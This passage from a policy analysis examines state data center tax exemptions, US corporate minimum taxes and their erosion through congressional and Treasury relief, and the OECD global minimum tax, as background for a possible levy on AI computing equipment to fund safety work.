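Competition between states makes it hard to keep caps on data center tax breaks. Pennsylvania once limited its rebate to $5 million a year. *Data Center EIS July Update* (2019), by the consultancy Econsult Solutions, argued that the state was falling behind states like Virginia, where the benefit was unlimited. Pennsylvania's share of the industry's jobs had dropped from 3.8 to 2.8 percent since 2008. The cap may not have caused the drop, since 25 states had created new incentives in the meantime, but a legislator reading the paper would probably have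 wanted to raise the cap.

### Virginia's exemption and its evaluations

Virginia's lawmakers created their exemption in 2008, partly to bring jobs to distressed areas, and its current form dates from 2010. In 2020 they lowered the minimums for distressed areas to $75 million in investment and 10 jobs, but very few data centers have qualified under those lower minimums. The exemption runs until 2035. In 2023 the legislature offered to extend it to 2040 for companies that invest $35 billion and create 1,000 jobs, and to 2050 for those that invest $100 billion and create 2,500. At the end of 2024, only Amazon's cloud business had such an extension.

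Virginia's legislative research body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), has evaluated the exemption several times. In 2019 it found the exemption "relatively effective" and estimated that 90 percent of the investment by companies using it would not have come to Virginia otherwise. Most of the argument about whether the exemption pays for itself depends on that percentage.

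A Virginia Department of Taxation report estimates that the state's data center exemption gains Virginia and its localities about $1.3 billion. Data center investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 should produce $5.3 billion in state and local tax over five years, which leaves $2.1 billion after subtracting the $3.2 billion operators saved through the exemption. The report then subtracts the $858 million that governments would have collected without the exemption, when a tenth of the investment would still have come and paid full tax.

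The same formula produces a loss if half the investment would have come anyway. Governments would then have collected about $4.3 billion without the exemption, or $2.2 billion more than they gain with it. To break even, the exemption must be responsible for about 75 percent of the investment.

It is hard to know which side of that line Virginia is on. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) says it is impossible to determine precisely how much the exemption influences where companies build. The report relies partly on interviews with data center companies, which have an interest in calling their tax break essential. The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *Weighing the costs and benefits of data centers in Georgia* also raises the concern that studies of incentives tend to overstate the effect of subsidies. But competing states offer similar exemptions, and a company choosing between two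 suitable sites has a reason to pick the one with the exemption.

Northern Virginia also had a strong fiber network, cheap power and nearby customers. These advantages probably matter more for the next data center in an established cluster than they did for the first, so the 90 percent figure looks high for recent investment there. It may be about right for a rural site that suits a company no better than one in North Carolina.

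The combined figures also don't show who gains. In fiscal 2023 the state bore about 74 percent of the lost revenue and localities bore the rest. At that ratio, the state gave up roughly $2.4 billion in fiscal 2024 and 2025, and localities gave up less than $0.9 billion. The state can expect $1.7 billion back and localities $3.6 billion, so the state would lose money even if the exemption had caused all of the investment. JLARC's own estimate is worse for the state, at 48 cents of additional state revenue for each dollar forgone (Wingfield 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*).

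JLARC estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, including indirect ones, but 59,000 of them came from construction. Operators keep receiving tax relief after construction ends because they continue to buy new servers, mostly from outside the state. To correct this mismatch, JLARC offered lawmakers the option of a partial exemption from 2035, under which operators would pay a state sales tax of 1 percent or 3 percent instead of the full 4.3 percent. The 1 percent rate would have raised about $160 million in fiscal 2023.

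### The 2026 compromise

Virginia's Senate voted in 2026 to end the state's data center tax exemption in January 2027, eight years early. The House wanted to keep it and add clean energy conditions. Governor Abigail Spanberger's office was wary of "going back on Virginia’s commitments" to companies that had already invested, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Officials Debate Whether It's Time to Scrap Tax Breaks* (2026). The dispute held up the state budget until June.

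The two chambers of the Virginia General Assembly finally kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centers use, from July 2026 to June 2028. The rate is slightly higher than in Salinas's federal bill. The *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) also covers power that operators generate themselves, so a company can't avoid the tax by building its own gas plant.

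Virginia may keep only $600 million a year from its new tax on data centers' electricity use and must refund anything above that, less its administrative costs. The tax reaches this limit at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. If data centers used 60 billion, they would pay $660 million and get about $60 million back, which would cut the effective rate from 1.1 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Supporters expected the tax to raise about $600 million a year from the start, so further growth in the industry may bring the state no additional revenue from it. Virginia has not capped its tax exemption for data centers, and in fiscal 2025 the state and its localities gave up more than three times the new tax's limit.

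### The case for exempting servers

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that these exemptions are not subsidies, because states usually exempt the machines in a factory and servers are a data center's machines. Such exemptions are meant to avoid the repeated taxation that Korinek and Lockwood warn about with tokens, which is a good argument for treating servers like other production equipment.

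The argument that business inputs shouldn't be taxed is weaker for the laws that states passed. A dental practice in Virginia that buys a server is also buying a business input, but it pays the tax because it isn't investing $150 million. A rule meant to keep tax off inputs would have no such minimum and no job target. These laws are meant to attract particular investments, so it's fair to judge them by what the state gets in return.

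A state that exempts data centers from sales tax mainly gets local property tax in return. Data centers provided 31 percent of local tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, in fiscal 2023, and they need few schools or roads. Loudoun used the money to lower its real estate tax, and Mecklenburg County used its share to build schools. But counties also compete for data centers, so a state that gives up sales tax may find that its counties have given up much of the property tax too. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission calculated that a data center with $150 million of computer equipment would pay $10.8 million over five years in the Virginia county that collects the most and $0.4 million in the one that collects the least.

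Developers can certainly move a project to another state before construction starts. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reports that losing the exemptions could raise costs by more than 7 percent. That difference could easily decide between two sites with equally good power supplies, but it matters less if the developer would have to wait years for power at the cheaper site.

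### Pauses and repeals

By the summer of 2026, several states were scaling back their tax exemptions for data centers. The governor of Illinois announced a two-year suspension in February. Arizona's budget froze its exemption through 2029, according to *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026). Pennsylvania's legislature passed a repeal in late June, according to *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them* (Corbley, 2026). In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine stopped accepting new applicants for the exemption in May, but in June lawmakers dropped their own effort to cut it.

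Ohio's lawmakers could have done little about the largest companies even if they had acted. Amazon, Meta and Google have contracts that exempt any data center they build in the state until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058 respectively, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). The director of the state's development department suggested trying to renegotiate, but the companies have little reason to agree.

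The Texas repeal bills filed in November differ on what happens to existing exemptions. HB 167 would leave much of the cost in place for years, because the 138 certified data centers would keep their exemptions until they expire, which could take 20 years. SB 293, as its author describes it, would end the exemptions on the day it took effect. That would raise money immediately but show companies that they can't rely on the state's promises. Within a day, 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect had signed on to SB 293.

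Washington State ended its tax exemption for replacement equipment in existing data centers but kept the exemption for new ones, according to TechRadar's *Tax breaks for AI infrastructure face growing scrutiny across states*. Operators can't easily move a finished building, so the state can tax replacement servers with less risk of losing the data center. Operators could still let old sites run down and put their new machines in another state. But if most of the benefit comes from construction, ending the exemption for replacement equipment is a sensible place to start.

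Better disclosure might have started these arguments sooner. A 2021 Virginia law requires every participating operator to report its purchases and tax savings, and JLARC's cost estimates rose once it had those reports. The law forbids the state to publish anything that would identify a company, although The Commonwealth Institute cites a JLARC finding that five companies received 82 percent of the benefit in 2023. Ohio's legislators said they had no idea how large their exemption had become. In Texas, SB 35, a bill for the 2027 session, would require large data centers to report their water use, after few of them answered a voluntary survey.

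### A levy on computing equipment

Suppose two states each charge a 6 percent sales tax on equipment, and a company wants to put $1 billion of servers in one of them. If both keep the tax, one of them collects $60 million. If either drops it, that state probably gets the data center, so the other drops it too. The company may then build where it would have built anyway, and neither state collects the tax. A state that introduced a safety levy on AI chips would face the same pressure, and most of its rivals already don't charge even their ordinary sales tax on data center equipment.

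A federal levy would avoid that problem because it would be the same in every state. It could also be small relative to the state exemptions. A 2 percent levy on the equipment Virginia exempted in fiscal 2025 would have raised about $660 million, roughly a third of what operators saved in sales tax. States might cut their electricity or property taxes to win projects, but this would reduce their own revenue, not the federal safety fund. Operators could still avoid the levy by moving abroad.

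A compute levy should cap its exemptions in dollars. A developer that has $10 billion of compute and faces a 2 percent levy saves $80 million if 40 percent of its use is exempt. If its compute triples, an uncapped exemption saves it $240 million and its effective rate stays at 1.2 percent. If the law caps the saving at $80 million, the developer owes $520 million and its effective rate rises to 1.7 percent. The effective rate then rises with growth, whereas Virginia's limit on its electricity tax makes it fall.

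The exemption should also expire within a few years, and no agency should be able to guarantee it by contract. JLARC recommends an expiration date so that lawmakers have to reconsider the cost, but Virginia offered an extension to 2050 when the original exemption still had twelve years left.

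## Corporate minimum taxes in the United States, 1969 to 2026

Since 1969, Congress has passed three general minimum taxes to collect something from profitable corporations however many deductions and credits they claim. Repealing those deductions and credits would be harder than repealing a state's sales tax exemption for data centers, because there are dozens of them and most have defenders. The revenue goes into the general budget, with none reserved for AI safety, but the taxes provide more than fifty years of evidence about what happens to a floor once lawmakers and officials start adjusting its base.

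### The add-on tax of 1969

The Treasury's original 1969 plan for a minimum tax covered only individuals. Its officials thought a few industries received most of the corporate tax breaks and that Congress should change those industries' rules directly. The Senate Finance Committee wanted corporations covered too, and Congress enacted a 10 percent tax on top of the ordinary income tax. The tax applied to "preferences", amounts that a company had left out of its taxable income by using certain tax breaks, such as fast depreciation of buildings and generous deductions for depleting mines. A company could first subtract its ordinary income tax and another $30,000 from its total preferences. A company with $100 million of preferences and $50 million of ordinary tax owed about $5 million extra.

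The committee preferred an add-on tax partly because companies could not easily escape it by merging. Under a tax that applies only when the ordinary bill is low, a company that pays little can merge with one that pays a lot, and the combined company may owe nothing extra. Congress gave up some of this protection by letting companies subtract their ordinary tax.

In 1970 Congress let companies also subtract unused ordinary tax carried over from up to seven earlier years. Corporate payments fell from $265 million that year to $157 million in 1975. Congress concluded that the tax was failing, and in 1976 it raised the rate to 15 percent, cut the $30,000 allowance to $10,000 and repealed the seven-year carryover. The timber industry kept both the carryover and, in effect, the old 10 percent rate. Payments rose from $193 million in 1976 to $525 million in 1981, though inflation probably explains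 part of the increase. The 1976 changes are an early case of lawmakers strengthening a floor.

Many corporations were still reporting large profits to shareholders while paying little tax. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed replacing the add-on tax with a 15 percent tax on a broad measure of profit, payable only if it exceeded the ordinary tax. Opponents said that banks' taxes would rise by more than half and that companies recovering from years of losses, such as Chrysler, would owe the tax as soon as they made a profit. Congress did not adopt the plan, but it passed a tax of the same kind in 1986.

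### Book profit and the 1986 tax

The Congressional Research Service's *The Corporate Minimum Tax* (1989) ranks the alternative minimum tax among the most important business changes in the Tax Reform Act of 1986. The minimum was 20 percent of income calculated with fewer deductions. A company could not use the research credit to reduce it, and past losses could offset at most 90 percent of the company's income. According to Sherlock and Gravelle, Congress wanted to ensure that no taxpayer with substantial income could avoid significant tax through exclusions, deductions and credits.

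For the first three years, the calculation also used book profit, the profit a company reports to its shareholders. Book profit is often higher than taxable income because accounting rules allow fewer or slower deductions. If a company's book profit exceeded its income under the other minimum tax rules, it had to add half of the difference to its minimum tax base. A company with $100 million of book profit and $20 million of income under those other rules added $40 million and owed 20 percent of $60 million, or $12 million, instead of $4 million.

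Congress wanted the tax to be fair and to look fair, and a company could hardly report healthy profits to its shareholders and none to the government. But Congress made the book-profit rule temporary. Critics worried that companies would respond by reporting lower profits, and Sherlock and Gravelle cite later research showing that they did. In the example, delaying $10 million of reported profit to a later year would have saved the company $1 million.

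The replacement from 1990 was a measure called adjusted current earnings, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff estimate the revenue effects of tax bills. It was based on tax rules instead of shareholder accounts, and companies had to add three-quarters of the difference instead of half. A 1989 House bill, H.R. 1761, would have merged this measure into the rest of the minimum tax so that companies needed only one set of calculations.

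Payments rose from $3.5 billion in 1989 to $8.1 billion in 1990. The stricter formula and the recession that began that year may each have contributed. The Treasury Department's *Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax Data* explains that companies tend to owe the minimum in downturns, when their investment and other expenses are large compared with their taxable income.

### Relief, erosion and repeal

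Most later relief measures concerned depreciation, the yearly deductions through which a company recovers the cost of equipment. The 1986 tax made companies take these deductions more slowly than the ordinary tax did, so companies that bought a lot of equipment were the most likely to owe it. Congress removed one of the two depreciation adjustments in 1993. In 1997 it let companies write off new equipment over the same number of years under both taxes, and it exempted companies with average receipts below $7.5 million.

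The payments in the table come from a Treasury paper, *The Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax Aggregate Historical Trends* (Carlson 2005), and the 2013 figure comes from the Congressional Research Service (2017).

| Year | Minimum tax paid | Share of all corporate income tax | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $2.2 billion | 2.6 percent | Tax begins, with half of excess book profit |
| 1990 | $8.1 billion | 8.4 percent | Three-quarters of excess adjusted earnings |
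| 1994 | $4.5 billion | 3.3 percent | One depreciation adjustment ends |
| 1998 | $3.3 billion | 1.8 percent | Small companies exempt |
| 1999 | $3.0 billion | 1.6 percent | Same write-off periods for new equipment |
| 2001 | $1.8 billion | 1.1 percent | Extra first-year depreciation for recent purchases |
| 2013 | $4.2 billion | About 1 percent | |

Exempting small companies cost little revenue, because those with less than $10 million in assets had paid about 7 percent of the tax in 1997. The number of companies paying it fell from 25,000 that year to 18,400 in 1998. The depreciation changes affected much more money, because companies with over $1 billion in assets paid roughly two-thirds of the tax in most years.

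In 2002 Congress introduced bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct part of the cost of new equipment immediately. The bonus was 30 percent at first and 50 percent from May 2003, and companies could use it under the minimum tax too. Between 2000 and 2002, the depreciation that companies had to add back for the minimum tax fell by more than 83 percent, although their ordinary depreciation deductions grew slightly.

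A minimum tax can work while collecting nothing if companies respond by claiming fewer reliefs and paying more ordinary tax, so low receipts alone do not show that it has failed. The payments in the table also leave out the extra ordinary tax paid by companies that could not use all their credits because of the minimum, of which there were 6,111 in 2002. But payments more than halved in 2001, a recession year, when the minimum should have collected more. The collapse in depreciation adjustments suggests that Congress had made the minimum tax more like the ordinary tax it was meant to back up. The rate was 20 percent throughout, so the minimum eroded without a rate cut.

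The tax was also partly a loan, because a company that paid the minimum could subtract the extra amount from its ordinary tax in later years. Between 1987 and 2002, companies paid $63.3 billion and claimed back $43.1 billion. From 1995 to 2001, they claimed back more each year than they paid.

Opponents used these figures to argue for repeal. The Heritage Foundation's *The Perfect Target for Tax Reform* points out that credits exceeded payments by $4.3 billion between 1995 and 2002. Chorvat and Knoll wrote in a 2002 paper for the Tax Foundation that the tax raised little, distorted investment and was expensive to comply with. The complaint about revenue was accurate, but Congress had caused much of the problem by granting reliefs. Each one reduced revenue without making the tax much simpler, so the compliance costs became harder to justify.

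Congress repealed the minimum tax for corporations in 2017. Sherlock and Gravelle give its complexity as one reason and note that it had become much less effective once its depreciation rules resembled the ordinary ones. The Joint Committee estimated that repeal would cost $40.3 billion over ten years. The same law cut the ordinary rate from 35 to 21 percent. If the minimum tax had stayed at 20 percent, companies with even modest deductions would have owed it.

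### The 2022 minimum tax, step by step

Five years later Congress returned to book profit. The Biden administration had proposed a 15 percent minimum for companies with more than $2 billion in annual profit, saying that a significant share of them paid no income tax. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 adopted the rate with a lower threshold. As Gravelle describes it, the calculation has seven main steps:

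1. A corporation checks whether its profits averaged at least $1 billion a year over three years. Once covered, it generally stays covered. Special rules bring in the American operations of large foreign groups.
2. It takes its book profit and adds back federal and foreign income taxes.
3. It replaces the depreciation in its shareholder accounts with the faster depreciation that tax law allows, and makes smaller adjustments for items such as pensions and wireless spectrum licenses.
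4. It subtracts earlier losses, up to 80 percent of the remaining income.
5. It takes 15 percent of the result and subtracts a credit for foreign taxes.
6. It compares this amount with its ordinary tax at 21 percent and owes the larger.
7. It uses business credits, such as the research credit, to cancel up to 75 percent of the total.

If the minimum tax is larger than the company's ordinary tax, the company can subtract the difference from its ordinary tax bill in a later year, as it could under the 1986 tax.

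Lawmakers kept the rate at 15 percent in every version of the tax but cut its expected revenue by almost a third before enacting it. The Joint Committee expected an earlier version to raise $313 billion over ten years. The allowances for depreciation and spectrum reduced that to $258 billion. Senators then removed language covering companies owned by private equity firms, which lowered the estimate by about another $35 billion, to $222 billion. Gravelle cites a *Washington Post* report that Senator Kyrsten Sinema helped the private equity firms win this relief.

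### A company that buys servers

If a company earns $20 billion a year before depreciation and buys $12 billion of servers in January, its shareholder accounts spread the cost over six years. It deducts $2 billion that year and reports a profit of $18 billion. For tax purposes, bonus depreciation lets it deduct the whole $12 billion at once. The bonus depreciation rate was 100 percent in 2022 and was due to shrink every year after that, but the 2025 tax law restored the full deduction.

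| | Ordinary tax | Minimum tax | Minimum tax without the depreciation allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before depreciation | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Depreciation | $12 billion | $12 billion | $2 billion |
| Income taxed | $8 billion | $8 billion | $18 billion |
| Rate | 21 percent | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| Tax | $1.68 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.7 billion |

The company owes $1.68 billion in ordinary tax, and the minimum adds nothing. If Congress had not allowed tax depreciation in calculating the minimum, the company would have owed $2.7 billion, or 15 percent of its reported profit. Research credits of $1 billion reduce the $1.68 billion bill to $680 million, or 3.8 percent of reported profit. The 75 percent cap on credits would allow $1.26 billion, so it doesn't affect the company.

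The minimum applies if the company has another deduction that book profit does not reflect. Stock given to employees is a common example, because the tax deduction is often larger than the expense in the shareholder accounts. An extra $4 billion of these deductions would cut the company's taxable income to $4 billion and its ordinary tax to $840 million. The company would instead owe the minimum tax, which would still be $1.2 billion. It could then cancel 75 percent of that with credits and pay $300 million.

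Without the minimum tax, the same company could have canceled 75 percent of $840 million in tax and paid $210 million. The minimum therefore collects an extra $90 million from a company that reports $18 billion in profit. Most of the weakness comes from reliefs Congress wrote into the law, before any official had interpreted it.

### Five notices from the Treasury and the IRS

The Biden administration proposed detailed rules for the tax in September 2024, and companies complained that the rules were too complex. The Trump administration's Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) then changed the calculation through five notices, which companies can use before the rules are final. *Additional Interim CAMT Guidance Tweaks AFSI Calculations* (Shaw) summarizes the notices.

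Notice 2025-27 gave corporations a simpler optional test of whether the tax covers them. The test mostly reduces paperwork, since a company with profit far below $1 billion has little reason to do the full calculation.

Notice 2025-28, issued in July 2025, concerned partnerships, which many private equity firms and large corporations use to hold investments. A corporation must count its share of a partnership's profit, but a small investor may not have the accounts needed to calculate it. Bloomberg Tax's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) reports that the notice offers two alternative methods, one of which lets partners with small interests use taxable income. If a corporation's share is $100 million in book income but $40 million in taxable income, using taxable income removes $60 million from its minimum tax base and can save it $9 million. Optional methods nearly always reduce revenue, since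 companies will choose whichever one gives the lower bill.

The IRS announced two more notices on September 30, 2025. Notice 2025-46 dealt with mergers, financially troubled companies and corporate groups. It largely dropped a proposed rule that could sharply increase companies' tax over a small difference in how they arranged a deal. It also loosened limits on using the past losses of acquired companies.

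Notice 2025-49 let companies ignore certain gains on investments they had not sold. The profits companies report to shareholders can include such gains, so if a company's stake in a startup rose by $5 billion, it could owe as much as $750 million in minimum tax on that gain before selling any shares. The relief is reasonable if the concern is that companies would have to pay tax on gains that had not brought in cash. The notice also let companies deduct the cost of goodwill bought before the tax became law. Goodwill is the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify. Tax law spreads its cost over 15 years, so $15 billion of goodwill can reduce the income subject to the minimum tax by $1 billion a year.

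Notice 2026-7 followed on February 18, 2026. It extended the goodwill relief to other intangible assets (Holland & Knight, 2026) and allowed faster deductions for repairs, certain production costs and low-cost supplies. It also weakened a proposed anti-abuse rule on deals involving foreign companies. The rule could automatically increase a company's tax if it used the tax value of certain foreign stock within two years, but the company can now try to show that it wasn't mainly avoiding tax.

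Several of the new deductions reduce what a company owes but don't count in the $1 billion test, according to *IRS Notice Adds Favorable CAMT AFSI Adjustments* (Strong, 2026). A company can therefore remain subject to the minimum tax while owing nothing under it.

### The relief for research costs

The most important part of Notice 2026-7 for technology companies concerns research spending from 2022 to 2024. In those years, companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. The 2025 tax law restored immediate deductions and let companies quickly claim what remained from the earlier years. Accounting Today's *IRS grants tech, pharma a tax break boost from Trump deduction* puts the accelerated tax savings from this backlog at $67 billion in 2026.

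Those deductions reduced taxable income but not the book profit used for the minimum tax, because companies had generally subtracted the research from book profit in the years they did it. For a company with $5 billion of income and a $3 billion backlog of deductions, ordinary tax would fall from $1.05 billion to $420 million. But its minimum tax would be $750 million, which would cancel more than half of the tax cut. Under the notice, the company also subtracts the $3 billion from its minimum tax base. This lowers the minimum to $300 million, so the company owes only the $420 million of ordinary tax.

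Trade groups, including the National Foreign Trade Council and the R&D Coalition, had asked for this change. According to Thomson Reuters, the IRS made it because ordinary taxable income would temporarily include two layers of research deductions, one for current work and one for the backlog. The companies had also paid more ordinary tax from 2022 to 2024 because of the slower deductions, so they could reasonably see the backlog as money they were owed.

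However, the same research costs now reduce the minimum tax base twice. The company subtracted them from book profit in 2022 to 2024 and subtracts them again when it claims the backlog. The first subtraction had no value for 2022 costs because the minimum tax began in 2023. For 2023 and 2024 costs, the relief does more than align the timing of the two taxes.

The $67 billion is the size of the whole backlog, not the cost of the notice. Companies would have kept much of that benefit without the notice, because many owe more ordinary tax than minimum tax even after claiming it.

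### Authority and lost revenue

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the minimum tax had disrupted productive business while "failing to deliver on promised tax revenues". The Treasury Department's *Treasury Issues Interim CAMT Guidance to Reduce Burdens, Support U.S. Investment* presents the 2026 notice as a way to make the rules clearer and cheaper to follow. Revenue was low partly because of the allowances Congress had made, and Bessent's own notices could only reduce it further.

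Michael Kaercher of the Tax Law Center at New York University said that the latest guidance "dismantles CAMT [the 2022 tax] rather than making appropriate adjustments". He argued that only Congress could repeal the tax and doubted that it would still raise much revenue. He also accused the Treasury of violating the spirit of an agreement that exempts American groups from other countries' top-up taxes. A blog post by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy repeats the Tax Law Center's description of the notices as a gradual repeal by regulation, and says that a group of senators had urged Bessent not to allow the research deductions.

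Congress gave the Treasury unusual freedom. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Interim Guidance and Adjustments Under the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* identifies section 56A(c)(15) of the tax code as the authority for the changes, and Gravelle describes the secretary's powers under the law as substantial. That authority supports adjustments that prevent double taxation or unworkable paperwork more strongly than it supports the research relief, because Congress wrote an allowance for faster depreciation into the statute in 2022 and could have done the same for research in 2025.

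A court may never settle the argument, because companies whose taxes fall have no reason to sue and American courts rarely let people challenge somebody else's tax cut. Congress can overrule the Treasury, but in February 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to reject Ron Wyden's resolution against the partnership notice.

That vote produced the clearest official figure for lost revenue. *Trump Undermined the Constitution to Give Corporations a $10 Billion Tax Cut* (Gardner, 2026) explains that tax legislation usually gets a Joint Committee estimate when it comes up for a vote. The committee estimated that the partnership notice would cost $10 billion over a decade. That is less than 5 percent of the $222 billion Congress originally expected from the tax, although the two estimates cover different years. The other notices did not get comparable estimates, so the total cost is unknown and could be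 much larger, especially since the research relief applies to companies with very large research budgets.

An agency can therefore reduce a tax without anyone publishing an estimate of the lost revenue, whereas a bill with the same effect would normally come with one. A compute levy that let an agency adjust the tax base would have the same weakness unless the law required a revenue estimate each time the agency granted relief.

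The Treasury planned to combine the notices into a full new proposal. In January 2026 an official expected the proposal late that year and final rules in 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Treasury Plans More Preliminary Guidance on Book-Income Tax* (2026). By May the proposal had been pushed back to February 2027, according to Moses (2026), *Corp. AMT Proposal Coming In February, Official Says*. Companies can benefit despite the delay because they can already use the 2026 notice for tax years that begin before the final rules appear. The Democratic majorities elected in November could pass a resolution against those rules, but President Trump could veto it.

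### Large technology companies below 15 percent

These rules help explain the low rates that ITEP calculated for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon for 2025. Sherlock and Gravelle describe ITEP's method in an earlier study. It divides companies' current federal income tax by their US profit, using figures from their financial reports. Current tax is the tax due on the year's income. It excludes deferred tax, which a company records as an expense now but expects to pay later.

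Ramzanali also quotes ITEP's estimates of each company's federal tax breaks in 2025. If a tax break means the difference between 21 percent of American profit and the tax due, the two sets of figures imply each company's approximate profit and tax due. The last three columns are calculated on that assumption.

| Company | ITEP's effective rate | Tax breaks | Implied profit | Implied tax | 15 percent of profit |
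|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 7.9 percent | $18.4 billion | $140 billion | $11.1 billion | $21.1 billion |
| Meta | 3.6 percent | $13.7 billion | $79 billion | $2.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Microsoft | 2.4 percent | $18.7 billion | $101 billion | $2.4 billion | $15.1 billion |
| Amazon | 1.4 percent | $17.4 billion | $89 billion | $1.2 billion | $13.3 billion |

Together the four companies would owe about $61 billion if they paid 15 percent of these profits, but their implied total tax is less than $18 billion. The gap doesn't mean they broke the law, because ITEP measures tax against all American profit, while the minimum tax is 15 percent of a smaller amount, after tax depreciation and other adjustments, minus credits. The server company above paid 3.8 percent for these reasons. A Brookings brief on the minimum tax therefore calls low corporate tax bills a policy choice.

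Forecasters did not expect the largest technology companies to avoid the new tax so easily. Gravelle reports two early studies that listed Amazon among the six companies likely to pay the most. Both studies accounted for tax depreciation, but they predated the 2025 tax law and the notices that followed.

### Whether faster depreciation only delays tax

A company can fairly argue that much of its missing tax is only delayed. The server company reported $18 billion in profit, and 21 percent of that is $3.78 billion, but it paid $680 million. Of the $3.1 billion difference, $1 billion came from research credits, which it never has to pay back, and $2.1 billion came from deducting the servers early. Over the next five years, it will have no deductions left for those servers, so it will pay an extra $420 million a year.

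On this view, the company's real benefit is the interest on the postponed tax. At 5 percent interest, postponing the $2.1 billion is worth about $280 million, or 2.3 percent of what the company paid for the servers. ITEP's measure makes the benefit look far larger because it counts the whole $2.1 billion in the first year and shows the repayment only in later years.

The argument is weaker for a company that keeps buying more. Gravelle notes that continued spending creates continued differences between book and taxable income. If the company bought $12 billion of servers every year, its book depreciation would catch up with its tax deductions in the sixth year. By then, it would have postponed $6.3 billion of tax, and it could keep postponing that amount as long as it kept replacing its servers. If it doubled its purchases every year, the tax deduction would exceed book depreciation by $10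 billion in the first year, $18 billion in the second and $34 billion in the third. AI companies' recent spending has looked much more like the second case.

Postponed tax can also shrink before the company pays it. A company that deducted equipment when the rate was 35 percent and earned the matching income after 2017 paid only 21 percent on that income. If Congress had raised the rate instead, the company would have paid more tax on that income than the deduction had saved.

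### Developers without profits and proposals on depreciation

No version of the minimum tax applies to loss-making developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and a higher rate would not change that. Such a developer would also pay little for some years after becoming profitable. For example, it might lose $10 billion a year for three years and then earn $12 billion a year. The minimum tax does not cover it in its first profitable year, because its three-year average is still a loss. The tax covers it by the third profitable year, but old losses can cancel 80 percent of its income, leaving $2.4 billion and a minimum tax of $360 million. Its ordinary tax, if the same losses count there, is $504 million, or 4.2 percent of its profit, so the minimum again adds nothing.

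Two senators have proposed changing depreciation instead of adding another minimum tax. Mark Warner of Virginia introduced S. 5054 in July 2026, and Wyden released similar plans the next month. Leddy reports that both proposals would deny bonus depreciation to businesses that control AI data centers. Neither proposal would send the extra revenue to safety research.

If the server company had to deduct the $12 billion in equal parts over five years, its deduction this year would fall to $2.4 billion and its ordinary tax before credits would rise from $1.68 billion to about $3.7 billion. Its minimum tax base would also rise, because that base follows tax depreciation. The company would recover the extra tax through larger deductions over the next four years, so its lasting cost would be about $230 million in lost interest at 5 percent. A levy of roughly 2 percent on the purchase of the servers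 would cost it about the same.

The Tax Foundation opposes both plans because it wants the tax code to treat all business investment alike. It would rather tax the profits that data centers eventually produce. That is a good argument against singling out servers if the only aim is an efficient income tax. ITEP also wants neutrality, but between machines and workers, so it favors slower deductions that would treat investing in automation no better than hiring people.

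Losing bonus depreciation would leave a loss-making developer that owns its servers with smaller losses to use later, but would not create a tax bill this year. A developer that rents servers from a profitable cloud company might pay sooner, if the cloud company passed on its higher costs in the rent.

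## The 15 percent global minimum tax

If one country taxes servers more heavily, companies can put their next data center in another. Governments have long worried about similar competition over corporate taxes, and in October 2021 more than 135 countries and jurisdictions agreed to limit it. Under the agreement, large multinationals would pay at least 15 percent on their profits in each place where they operate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, coordinated the agreement and published model rules that December. The global minimum tax is separate from the American 15 percent tax on book profit, and the agreement reserves none of the revenue for AI safety.

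Governments do not have to adopt the rules, but those that do must follow the common approach. The other members must accept the results, even when a foreign government taxes one of their own companies.

### How much a company owes

The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021) applies the tax to any group that operates in more than one country and had revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years. It counts the revenue of every company in the group's consolidated accounts, so a group can't avoid the tax by splitting into subsidiaries. But liability jumps at the threshold, so a group that earns €80 million in a zero-tax country could owe up to €12 million a year once it reaches it.

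Because the threshold is based on revenue, the minimum tax also applies to AI developers that lose money overall. They would generally owe extra tax only where a subsidiary makes a profit and pays less than 15 percent tax on it.

The calculation has four steps, which the group repeats for every country:

1. It adds up the profits of all its companies in the country, starting from the figures in its financial accounts.
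2. It divides the income tax on those profits by the profits to get an effective rate.
3. It subtracts that rate from 15 percent.
4. It applies the difference to the profits, after leaving out an amount based on its payroll and equipment there.

The "top-up tax" is calculated country by country, which makes the rule much stricter than a worldwide average would be. A company that earns €100 million in a country with a 30 percent tax and another €100 million in a country with no tax pays 15 percent on average. It would owe nothing more if the rule used that average, but under the OECD's rules it owes up to €15 million on the untaxed profit.

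### Which country collects the top-up

The country where the company earned the profit has the first claim to the top-up if it has passed a domestic top-up tax that meets the OECD's standards. Otherwise, the top-up generally goes to the country where the group's ultimate parent company is based, according to the OECD's *Pillar Two Model Rules in a Nutshell*. ("Pillar Two" is the official name for this half of the 2021 agreement.) If the parent's country hasn't adopted the rules, a country where the group has an intermediate holding company can collect the top-up instead.

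The last resort is the undertaxed profits rule. Other countries where the group operates can deny its companies tax deductions until the companies have paid the missing tax. Those countries divide the missing tax half according to each country's share of the group's employees and half according to its share of the group's tangible assets. A country with 60 percent of the relevant employees and 40 percent of the assets would collect half of the missing tax.

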